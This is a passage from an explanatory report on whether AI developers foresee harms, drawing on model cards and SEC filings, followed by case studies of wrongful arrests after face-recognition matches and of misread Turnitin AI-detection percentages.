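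How much a provider has to do after release is also unsettled. Under the explanatory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them. A company that runs its model on its own website can watch for such attempts and fix the weaknesses they exploit, but a company that has published its model for download cannot recall the copies. The regulation specifies only that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system.

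## How well developers foresee the harms that occur

Measuring how well developers foresee harms requires a record of what they expected before release and a record of what went wrong afterwards. Both are hard to get, because companies keep most of their risk analyses private and nobody has a complete list of the harms AI systems cause. Two large studies have used public sources instead. One compared model cards with incidents known mostly from press reports, and the other did the same with companies' filings for investors.

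### What developers write in model cards

The RiskRAG researchers had found that few model cards discuss risks and that most of those copy the discussion from other cards. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined what the risk sections contain, using 461,181 cards downloaded from Hugging Face in July 2024. Of the 64,116 cards with such a section, 52,983 contained only the unfilled default template. About 2% of all the cards (9,668) contained anything of substance. The share of cards with a risk section had fallen from 17% in a 2022 collection to 14%, and the original sections had become slightly shorter.

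The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the individual risks and removed duplicates, leaving 2,863. They compared developers' concerns with 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks that researchers have proposed, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They grouped all three sets into the same seven categories.

Developers wrote mostly about two of these. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the risks they mentioned, and technical failures and limitations 37%. The corresponding shares of incidents were 27% and 24%. The other five categories received much less attention from developers:

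| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The gap between the harms developers foresee and those that occur is widest for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of the incidents, including deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The model card for one text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", which hints at this kind of fraud but wouldn't help anyone prevent it.

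The weight researchers gave to malicious use was much closer to its share of incidents, but they gave social and economic harm far more weight than its share. Rao and colleagues consider this emphasis forward-looking because such harms develop slowly and are hard to trace to a particular system.

These percentages measure how much attention each category gets, which is only loosely related to foresight. The developers' column counts all 37,401 mentions of a risk, so a paragraph that a thousand people copied counts a thousand times. The researchers also didn't check what later happened to each model. A developer who publishes a program for labelling nouns and verbs has little reason to write about fraud, so a low overall share for fraud is partly reasonable if many models are like that. The figures show that developers as a group write very little about deliberate misuse, but not which developers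 should have foreseen it.

Over-reliance is the category closest to misinterpretation, and its 2% share of incidents is probably an undercount. The false alert at Kenwood High School, for example, could easily be classified as a technical failure, although the police came because of how people relayed the alert.

### What companies tell their investors

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) followed individual companies over time. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in public filings, and misleading statements can make them legally liable. The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had developed or deployed the systems involved. They used Anthropic's Claude models to sort incidents and filings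 into the same 24 types of risk, and compared samples with a human coder's labels, which mostly matched.

For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had company filings from both before and after. In 950 of these, or half, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved either before the incident or in its next filing. In another 99, it disclosed the risk only afterwards. In the remaining 852, or 45%, the company had disclosed the right type of risk in advance.

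Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. These warnings can leave out problems specific to AI, whose behaviour depends on its training data and can change when the provider updates it.

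Tesla probably explains part of the difference between providers and deployers. It had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, many of them crashes involving driver assistance. The study does not count private drivers as deployers, so most of these incidents would raise the figure for providers. Even so, the low figure for deployers is worrying because they can best see how their own staff use a result.

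The type of harm mattered even more. Companies had disclosed the risk in advance for 62% of system failures, including errors and security breaches, but for only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

### Why filings are a weak measure of foresight

Companies write filings for investors, and the legal test for disclosing a risk is whether a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company can therefore foresee a harm and leave it out because it would cost the company too little. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues think a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in companies of that size.

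A company can also disclose a risk without having foreseen the specific harm. Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing the risk behind a later incident, in which its Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations. The researchers had two language models check 94 incidents where the company had disclosed the risk both before and after the incident. By the main model's count, 46 of the matching passages described the harm for the same kind of system, 43 were more general and 5 didn't describe it at all. The 45% is therefore a generous estimate of how often companies foresaw a specific problem.

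Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Most of this improvement does not seem to come from companies learning from their own incidents. Most of the new disclosures came in a wave after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and in only 6% of cases where a company began to disclose a type of risk had it experienced an incident of that type within the previous year. Some companies may have been thinking harder about AI, while others may have added disclosures because their competitors had.

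### What incident databases leave out

Both studies need a list of the harms that occurred, and incident databases provide a skewed one. They miss unreported harm, and they overrepresent large companies and English-speaking countries because they depend on press coverage. They also include unproven allegations. People harmed by a misread result are particularly easy to miss, because they may never learn that a score influenced a decision about them.

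The measured share of malicious use also depends on the database. Malicious use makes up 22% of the 869 incidents in Rao and colleagues' study but 43% of the 9,001 in Allmendinger and colleagues' collection. Some of this difference may reflect a real increase in misuse, since the second collection runs about twenty months later. But that collection also includes incidents from a monitor that automatically groups news stories, and news outlets may report scams more often than other harms. These figures therefore cannot establish what share of AI harm is malicious.

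Linking incidents to companies skews the data again, this time in the opposite direction. Malicious use falls to 8% of the incidents that the researchers could match to filings, largely because reports of scams often don't identify whose system the scammer used. The matching also excludes companies that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. We therefore can't learn much from the filings about whether companies foresee deliberate misuse, where the model cards showed the widest gap.

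### Whether the tools improve foresight

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports that many templates and frameworks exist for assessing the impact of AI. However, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) noted that impact assessment forms had received only limited empirical evaluation. In that classroom study, teams filled in one of three such forms for an invented chatbot.

The clearest evidence that a tool can help people think of more possible harms comes from Farsight, which shows developers past incidents and possible harms while they write prompts. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) recruited 42 people at Google with experience writing prompts. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser. They then spent up to 25 minutes considering a different application with one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version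 called Farsight Lite, or a written guide based partly on Microsoft's harms modelling. Finally, they listed possible harms from an article summariser without help.

Participants who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms on average in the last task than in the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more. The group with the written guide named 0.14 fewer, almost no change. Each group had only 14 people. The last task came straight after the training, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

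The study also doesn't show that the ideas were better. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of them members of the research team, rated how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which aid the participant had used. The average ratings did not improve, but the raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed an improvement. The disagreement also gives reason to doubt foresight in general, since even experienced people couldn't agree on which harms were likely.

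The RiskRAG studies examined how people use risk information when choosing a model. In the first, Rao and colleagues asked 50 developers to write to a manager requesting approval for a model, and 74% preferred RiskRAG's report to an ordinary model card. In the second, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a job such as subtitling broadcasts. They then read about a past incident, saw either RiskRAG's reports or the ordinary cards, and could change their choice.

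Three of the researchers scored the participants' explanations. With RiskRAG, developers and designers named more risks and argued better for their choices, and developers also named more mitigations. The improvement among media professionals was not statistically significant. These results are some evidence of better reasoning, but they can't show whether participants made better choices, because the researchers had deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer.

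The 86.2% preference rate that Tang and colleagues report for RiskLens measures GPT-4o's preferences, not users'. For 50 products, GPT-4o compared past incidents recommended by RiskLens with incidents found by a simple text search, and preferred those from RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons. GPT-4o had also supplied the marks from which RiskLens learned to rank incidents, so the result partly shows that RiskLens had learned GPT-4o's preferences. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which makes the result more credible, but the check was small and not independent.

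In the RiskLens user study, 21 graduate students and researchers drew plans for assessing the risks of a product, used the tool and then revised their plans. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including completeness, rigour and their own confidence. The study had no control group, so a second attempt without the tool might also have produced higher ratings. In the RiskRAG study, by contrast, developers and media professionals became less confident after reading about the risks, whichever kind of report they saw. Lower confidence may be a healthy reaction to learning about a problem, so confidence is not a reliable measure of foresight.

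To test ECHO, Tantalaki and colleagues had 251 students read its vignettes and choose up to two harms from a list for each one. The researchers pooled the students' answers with ChatGPT-4's. For a story about a diagnostic model too simple to capture the patterns in its data, 80% of the answers included worse health for the patient, which seems sensible. Because the list supplied the harms, the experiment couldn't test whether the students would have thought of them unaided. Some students selected violence for stories that contained none. Tantalaki and colleagues also left harms to society off the list because they are hard to trace to particular design decisions, so the method as tested would not fill the largest gap in the company filings.

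None of these studies measured whether fewer people came to harm. That would require following many products for years, some built with a tool and some without, and serious incidents are rare enough that even a large study might find no difference. An easier test would be to give people descriptions of products as they were before release, ask them to predict the harms, and compare their predictions with what happened. The incidents would have to be more recent than the training data of any language model involved, or the model might reproduce them from that data instead of predicting them.

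### Unpredictable people or weak incentives

In the model card study, Rao and colleagues suggest that developers pay too little attention to malicious use and misinformation because these harms depend on what people decide to do with a model, which is hard to predict. The disagreement among Farsight's raters supports this to some extent. But researchers devoted 17% of their list to malicious use, against developers' 4%, so the general danger was foreseeable. Unpredictability therefore explains why developers miss a particular scam better than it explains why they don't mention scams at all.

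The other explanation is that developers have little incentive to look for harms. The untouched templates are the most direct evidence, because a developer who leaves the template's question unanswered probably hasn't tried to predict anything. But many of these developers may be adapting someone else's model in their spare time, and may assume that the original developer has dealt with the risks. Effort does seem to help, since people in the Farsight study named more harms after less than half an hour with the tool.

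The filings support the same conclusion. In August 2018 Microsoft publicly disclosed five types of AI risk, including discrimination and false information. At the end of 2022, no more than 5% of the companies in the study were disclosing any given one of these types. The other companies could have read Microsoft's filing, so they are very unlikely to have thought such harms impossible to foresee, but they may have judged them unimportant for their own business. That could also explain why companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk in 42% of fraud incidents, since the victims bear most of the cost and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. But Allmendinger and colleagues had no data on what incidents cost the companies, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed risk would have cost a company little or was one it should have reported.

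Two earlier studies they cite are better evidence that incentives change behaviour. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI developers reduced the differences in their systems' error rates between groups after an independent audit made those differences public. Neither improvement required predicting anything new, because the injuries and errors were already occurring and could be counted.

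## Face recognition: a similarity score taken for an identification

Some misuse is easy to foresee. Police forces have known for years that face recognition software can point to the wrong person, and many forbid officers to treat its results as proof, but officers still arrest people because of these results. By June 2026, US police had wrongly arrested at least 15 people after false matches, according to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation that has represented several of those arrested in court.

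At least two more cases have been reported since then. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes an assistant manager at a Jacksonville supermarket who deputies wrongly charged with trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. In Kentucky, a man police jailed for cheque fraud is suing the detective who relied on a face recognition match.

### How a face search works

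A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, which is often a frame from a security camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers representing the features it uses to tell faces apart. It then compares this template with those of all the pictures in a database, often mugshots and driving licence photos, and gives each pair a similarity score.

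Many systems treat the two templates as arrows in a space of several hundred dimensions and measure the angle between them. The score for templates *a* and *b* is the cosine of that angle, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|). It equals 1 if the arrows point the same way and is close to 0 if the templates have little in common. The developer can then convert it to any scale. Some systems show a percentage and others a number from 0 to 1,000, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida man. The same two photographs could therefore score 93% in one product and 71% in another without either score being wrong.

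Finally, the software ranks the faces by score and returns the highest as a list of candidates. The operator may be able to set a minimum score. Otherwise the software can return a fixed number of the closest faces, so every search produces somebody. A list can contain dozens or even hundreds of faces, and the right person may be far down it or missing.

### Why 93% is not a 93% chance

In Dillon's case, a colleague told the investigating officer that the software had found "a 93% match". This was a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man in the picture, though it is natural to read it that way. Working out that chance would require information that a similarity score doesn't include: how often pictures of different people score as high, how many pictures the software searched, and how likely the culprit was to be among them.

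At a given threshold, searching more pictures produces more false matches. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs a system called FACES (Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System). In 2022, it held more than 38.5 million images, and at least 196 law enforcement agencies could use it. Suppose its operators set a threshold so strict that pictures of two different people passed it only once in a million comparisons. A single search of the whole database would still let through about 38 pictures of innocent people.

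If the culprit's picture passed too, it would be one of about 39. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database and, if so, a 90% chance that their picture passes. Over many searches, only about 1% of the pictures that passed would show the culprit. When the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, however high the scores.

An officer can do much better than 1% by looking only at the top of the list. In 2018 NIST, the US standards institute, reported that the best algorithms failed to find the right person in just 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photos, down from 4% four years earlier, and the leading algorithms have improved since. But this failure rate applies when the person is in the database and the search photo is a reasonably good portrait. If the person is missing, the top candidate is the best lookalike among millions of strangers,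 and a bigger database will usually contain a closer one. So the top candidate is right only about as often as the culprit is in the database and the picture is good enough, and a detective with a blurry image of a stranger usually can't know whether either condition holds.

Security cameras rarely take good pictures of faces. Dillon's lawyers quote guidance from the US forensic standards body that recommends 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and more than the minimum if conditions are not ideal. Shadows, a turned head or an unusual expression also make the template less reliable.

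The error rate also depends on whose face it is. NIST's 2019 tests of software that compares one photo with another found that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. A threshold that lets through four lookalikes for one group might let through forty or more for another. Dillon is white, but one of his lawyers, Nathan Freed Wessler, told Action News Jax that almost everyone in the known wrongful arrest cases was Black.

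James Craig, a former police chief of Detroit, estimated that face recognition would misidentify people 96% of the time if officers used it by itself, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in an earlier case. This was an off-the-cuff estimate, not a measurement. An officer who chose at random from a list of 25 people that included the culprit would also be wrong 96% of the time.

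### The person who reads the list

Normally a person reviews the candidates before passing on a name. This should remove some of the errors, but it also adds new ones, because people are bad at matching unfamiliar faces. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students.

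Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better than either group. Dillon's lawyers similarly put the average error rate of professional examiners at about 30% on simulated searches. So expertise helps, but a specialist's choice is still weak evidence. The person who runs a search for a small police department may also not be a specialist.

Identifying a suspect from a candidate list is hard because the software has already removed the people who are fairly easy to rule out. Those who remain are the ones it rated most similar to the suspect, and a human reviewer often sees the resemblance too. NIST's accuracy figures measure the software alone, so they don't show how often the software and its user together choose the right person.

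### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman from Fort Myers, sued the police in June 2026. The following account comes from his lawyers' amended complaint of July 2026. They state some of it only "upon information and belief", meaning they think it is true but have not confirmed it.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach responded to a report that a man in a McDonald's had repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning an officer watched the surveillance footage at the restaurant and took two photographs of the screen with his phone. In them, the man's face is partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that the department sent these photographs, not the footage, to neighbouring police forces to see if anyone recognised the man.

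A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and emailed the result to the investigating officer on 15 December. The officer's notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe the email left out the number of other candidates the search had returned, their scores, the poor quality of the photographs and any reminder that the result was only a lead.

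The officer phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and had never been to Jacksonville Beach, only passed its exit on the highway. He also mentioned a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to Dillon, the officer replied that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the video and was convinced they showed the same man.

On 10 January 2024 another officer showed six photographs, including Dillon's, to the restaurant's manager. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Two days later an analyst searched the records of automatic licence-plate readers for Dillon's two vehicles and found no record of either in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

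The case file has no entries from 19 January until 31 July, when the officer applied for an arrest warrant. A judge signed it the next day. On 26 August a deputy arrested Dillon at home, and Dillon spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped all charges about two months later.

The lawyers allege that the officer left out of his application nearly everything that pointed away from Dillon:

| Evidence | Pointed towards Dillon? | Independent of the face search? | In the application? |
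|---|---|---|---|
| "93% match" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manager's choice of his photograph | Yes | No | Yes |
| No sign of his vehicles in the county | No | Yes | No |
| Manager's description of the man as a regular customer | No | Yes | No |
| His denial and his description of his scar | No | Yes | No |

None of the omitted evidence was conclusive. Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car, plate readers don't cover every road, and guilty people also deny accusations. But the manager had described the man as a regular, and someone who lived five hours away was very unlikely to be one. That should have raised serious doubts about her choice of photograph. She had been busy that night and had not seen or heard everything, so her identification relied largely on having seen the man in the restaurant several times before.

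The police also had other ways to find the man. He had not ordered at the counter, so his lawyers think he probably used the McDonald's app or website, which would have left a record of his phone number, email address or payment card. If he was a regular, older footage may have shown him more clearly. The lawyers believe the police never asked for the records or the older footage.

### Why the line-up repeated the error

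The warrant application presented the manager's choice as a second identification of the man the software had found. A line-up usually provides new evidence, because an innocent suspect has no particular reason to look more like the culprit than the other people in it, known as fillers, do. Police choose fillers because they resemble the suspect.

A face search removes this protection. If the software returns an innocent person, it does so because that person looks like the culprit. The police then choose fillers who look like the innocent person, and who therefore tend to look less like the culprit. A witness comparing the six photographs with her memory will probably choose the innocent person, even if she is careful and honest. Dillon's lawyers call such an identification "the same algorithmic error surfacing twice".

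An example with invented numbers illustrates how much weaker the evidence becomes. Suppose that witnesses pick the culprit 70% of the time when he is in the line-up. They would pick an innocent suspect perhaps 10% of the time if the police found him through an anonymous tip, and perhaps 50% of the time if they found him through a face search. Being picked therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 7 after a tip, but by only 1.4 after a face search. If the suspect had a one-in-ten chance of being guilty before the line-up, being picked raises that chance to about 44% after a tip and about 13% after a face search.

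A line-up held after a face search can still help to rule someone out, because a witness who rejects all six photographs gives the police a good reason to doubt the match. It can't do much to confirm the match, even when the witness is confident, since an honest witness can be very sure about a close lookalike.

In more than half of the 15 known cases, according to the ACLU, a witness picked the wrong person from photographs after a false match. One of these cases also involved the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. In March 2026 police arrested Jalil Richardson for a car theft in Jacksonville, although he had been at work 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. Dillon's lawyers allege that the sheriff's staff called the result an "85% match" and checked it only by showing the victim a line-up. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping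 case* (2026) reports that Richardson spent more than 50 days in jail, while Dillon's lawyers say he spent nearly three months there.

Porcha Woodruff sued a Detroit officer who had her arrested after a false match and a photo line-up. In a brief for her case, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness's identification is inherently suggestive if it rests solely on the result of a face search. After a hearing in April 2025, the judge ruled for the officer (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*).

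### Whose mistake it was

The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named the Jacksonville Beach police, the Jacksonville sheriff and the Pinellas sheriff as defendants. The amended version from July drops the Pinellas sheriff and no longer identifies the system that the Jacksonville sergeant searched.

Before that, the Pinellas office had responded that "Facial recognition results are never 'matches'" and that an officer has to establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, by independent means (Hipos and Yu, 2026, *Man sues law enforcement*). The office said that it had proper safeguards and that any officer who relied on the photograph alone was solely liable. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the office also blamed "a people problem" and said its agreement with the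 Jacksonville Beach police required officers to take training before using the system.

The Jacksonville Beach police told reporters only that they send all warrant requests to the state attorney's office, which alone decides whether to proceed. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) reports that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office declined to comment because of the lawsuit. But its sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said of any officer who came to him with a face recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office".

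All three agencies have a point. Pinellas told users not to rely on results alone, the Jacksonville office did not apply for the warrant, and a prosecutor and a judge both had the chance to stop it. But the prosecutor and the judge could only weigh what they were shown, and if the lawyers are right, that was a percentage and a confident witness, without the evidence against either. Similarly, doubts about the Kenwood gun alert did not reach the people who acted on it.

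The "people problem" explanation also doesn't fully excuse an organisation that runs a face search system. Police in ten states had made wrongful arrests of this kind by June 2026, so the organisation should expect this misuse, and it can make it harder. Dillon's lawyers list safeguards that they believe the Jacksonville office lacked, including a minimum picture quality, a ban on calling results "matches", a warning with every result, and a duty to pass on the scores of all the candidates. The software could enforce some of these, for example by refusing a picture with too few pixels between the eyes or by never showing a percentage.

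Jacksonville had already had a warning in 2015, in a $50 drugs case. An analyst sent detectives one man's photograph and criminal record and told them he was the likely culprit, although FACES had given the match a low score. The analyst later testified that she didn't understand how the algorithm worked, and detectives conceded that nobody had given them pictures of the other candidates. The man maintained that the match was false but could not get enough information before his trial to challenge it. Leaving out the percentage would not have helped, because the analyst's words had made a weak result look strong.

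A warning on the result can get lost in the same way. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, warns on its results that they cannot provide a reliable identification. According to the ACLU of Ohio, Cleveland police used such a result to apply for a search warrant in a murder case and hid from the judge that they had relied on face recognition. The trial judge later suppressed the evidence they had found, and prosecutors appealed.

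### The rule that a match is only a lead

Police departments usually try to limit this risk with a rule that officers may treat a match as an investigative lead but not as an identification. The Jacksonville Beach police adopted such a rule in April 2022, more than a year before the incident. Their order describes results from FACES as "strictly investigative leads" and requires officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination and not solely" on the software.

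The order's weakness is the word "solely". The order doesn't specify what other evidence an officer needs, so an officer could easily conclude that a line-up was enough, and so follow the rule without learning much about whether the match was right. Dillon's lawyers go further, arguing that the order "invited precisely the conduct it was supposed to prevent". That may be a little unfair, since an officer without any such order could have gone straight from the match to the warrant.

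Some officers apparently do that even when their department has a rule against it. The Kentucky man, Alain Vizcay Osorio, is suing a detective in the city of Florence. According to his complaint, the city's police policy also treats face recognition only as a source of leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after Vizcay Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from many lawsuits.

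This gives the rule more force, because an officer who breaks it may now have to pay damages, at least if other courts agree. But the judge was deciding whether the case could continue, not whether Osorio's account was true. The ruling also concerns a match with no other evidence. The known cases more often involve a match followed by a line-up built around it, and the ruling doesn't settle whether such a line-up would count as corroboration.

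Other departments have similar rules. A model policy for local police from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that a face search does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. Angela Lipps of Tennessee alleges that police in North Dakota treated a match as probable cause and had no corroborating evidence. She spent six months in jail, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026).

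More training is the obvious remedy. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, reports that a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Reno, Nevada, now depends on whether the police provided enough of it. Accounts of the training in the Jacksonville Beach case conflict. Pinellas says its agreement required training, while Dillon's lawyers believe the department gave its officers no adequate training on the technology's limits. Even good training would need to cover line-ups specifically, because an officer who has learned only that matches can be wrong will look for confirmation, and a line-up seems an obvious way to get it.

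### Requiring independent evidence

Detroit has stricter rules, which it agreed to in June 2024 when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams for $300,000. Its police had arrested him in January 2020 after a false match and a line-up, and held him for about thirty hours. They may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face search, or on a face search followed directly by a line-up. After a face search, they may not hold a line-up unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit earlier cases in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. Indiana also prohibits arrests based only on a match and a line-up, according to the ACLU.

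The rule on line-ups matters because a line-up can do lasting damage. A witness who has picked an innocent person's photograph may remember that face afterwards, and an officer with a signed statement has less reason to keep looking. Under Detroit's rule, the investigation of Dillon should have stopped before the manager saw any pictures, because only the face search connected him to the restaurant.

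It is not always obvious which evidence is independent of the face match, but a useful test is whether an innocent lookalike would probably fail to match it. Phone records, a fingerprint or a payment at the restaurant would pass this test, because merely resembling the culprit would not produce them. A second witness who picks the same photograph would not pass, and neither would a matching age or build, since the software is likely to return people of roughly the same age anyway.

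The stricter rule could prevent the police from using a correct match when a stranger commits a crime and leaves behind only a picture, since there may be no independent evidence to find. Supporters of the looser rule can reasonably say that it lets detectives follow up such cases. But a correct match usually gives detectives a name, which makes other evidence much easier to look for. They can check where the person was, how the person's phone or car was being used, and whether the person had any connection with the place. If they find nothing, the most likely explanation is often that the match was wrong.

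A rule also cannot stop an officer who hides evidence. If the officer in Dillon's case knowingly left out the plate search, he might have ignored a stricter order too. But under Detroit's rule, supervisors, prosecutors and judges can easily check whether anything besides appearance links a suspect to the crime, and in Dillon's case nothing did.

There is little evidence so far of how well these rules work. The ACLU's list includes three wrongful arrests in Detroit, in July 2019, January 2020 and February 2023, and none since the settlement. This is encouraging, but at the earlier rate of about three in five years, two years without a case would not be surprising even if nothing had changed.

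Cases also take a long time to emerge. Police in St. Louis wrongly arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but the public heard of it only in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's arrest, at the request of police in Maryland, took almost five years to become public. A wrongful arrest in Detroit in 2025 might therefore not emerge until 2030.

At least twenty US jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and the state of Vermont, have banned police from using face recognition, according to Dillon's lawyers. A ban that police obey would prevent this kind of arrest, but police would also lose correct leads, and nobody has published the figures needed to weigh the arrests prevented against the leads lost. To produce those figures, police forces would have to record every search, including unsuccessful ones, and note whether independent evidence later confirmed or ruled out the person they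 picked.

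## AI-writing detectors: a percentage taken for proof of cheating

Universities have a similar problem to the police, often with less evidence. A detective with a doubtful face match can look for phone records or a card payment, but a lecturer who suspects that AI wrote an essay may have only the essay. Plagiarism software finds the passage a student copied, so anyone can compare the two texts. An AI-writing detector has no original to compare the essay with, so, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, nobody can cross-check its output.

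Turnitin, an American company that already sold plagiarism software to universities, launched one of the most widely used detectors in April 2023. By July, almost 98% of the institutions using Turnitin had enabled it, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023).

### What the percentage counts

Turnitin's model scores each sentence between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account, and labels the sentence as AI if the score is above a threshold. The percentage in the report is the share of sentences with that label. It covers only "qualifying text", which means prose in full sentences, and excludes headings, lists, tables and references. The model doesn't process English documents with fewer than 300 words of prose.

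If an essay has 60 such sentences and the model labels 24 of them as AI, the report shows 40%. This is not the probability that AI wrote the essay, nor the probability that the student cheated, which also depends on whether the assignment allowed AI. The percentage doesn't measure the model's confidence either, because all 24 sentences could be just over the threshold or far above it.

The misreading is most dangerous at a score of 100%, which looks like certainty but means only that the model labelled every sentence as AI-written. On a short essay, such a score is also less remarkable than it looks. Turnitin explains that results for documents of a few hundred words are mostly "all or nothing" because the model has only a single segment to assess.

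Even people who advise universities can misread a detector's percentage. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, warns against relying too much on detectors but describes their typical output as a likelihood that a student used AI, "i.e., an 85% likelihood". That may be true of some products, but not of Turnitin's, the detector in the main court case the guide discusses.

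### How Turnitin changed the display

Turnitin foresaw that universities might treat the score as proof. Its *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023), from just before the launch, warned against using the score as the sole basis for action against a student. Other messages from Turnitin were more confident, such as an early blog post, *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, which told readers that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is".

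Turnitin did not foresee where its detector would make errors. Seven weeks after the launch, the company reported that real use was producing different results from its laboratory tests (Turnitin, 2023). It had run 800,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT through the detector and found that false positives were more common when the score was below 20%. It marked those scores as less reliable with an asterisk. It also raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words and changed how it handled the first and last sentences of a document, where the model had made more mistakes.

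The same update gave two error rates. The document rate was the share of human-written documents that would get a score above 20%, and it was under 1%. The sentence rate was the share of highlighted sentences that a person had written, and it was about 4%. On average, then, a highlighted sentence had about a 96% chance of being AI-written, but a lecturer might wrongly apply that figure to every essay. In an essay written without AI, every highlighted sentence is a mistake. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*, Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, advised lecturers to use the highlights to start a conversation, not to draw a conclusion.

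In 2023 Turnitin considered hiding scores under 20%, but teachers objected that they would lose information and the chance to exercise academic judgement. According to the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, since July 2024 the company has shown results from 1% to 19% as an asterisk, with no number or highlights, to avoid potential false positives.

Hiding a low score is a stronger measure than labelling it, because a lecturer can ignore an asterisk beside "15%" and quote the number anyway. But students who let AI write a sixth of an essay will usually not be caught, and lecturers can still tell from the bare asterisk that the detector flagged something. Hiding low scores also doesn't protect students from false scores of 20% or more, which are the most likely to lead to a hearing.

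OpenAI went further and withdrew its own detector within six months of launching it in January 2023. *Reimagining pharmacology education* reports that the tool caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that a text was AI-written by less than three. A detector that flagged 85% of AI-written essays and 1% of the others would multiply the odds by 85. The case for keeping such a tool is much stronger, if the figures hold outside the developer's own tests.

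### The same score in different classes

Turnitin still aims to flag fewer than 1% of human-written documents, and it tests every update on 700,000 papers from before ChatGPT. It accepts missing some AI writing to keep false positives this low. A document with a score of 50% could be as much as 65% AI-written.

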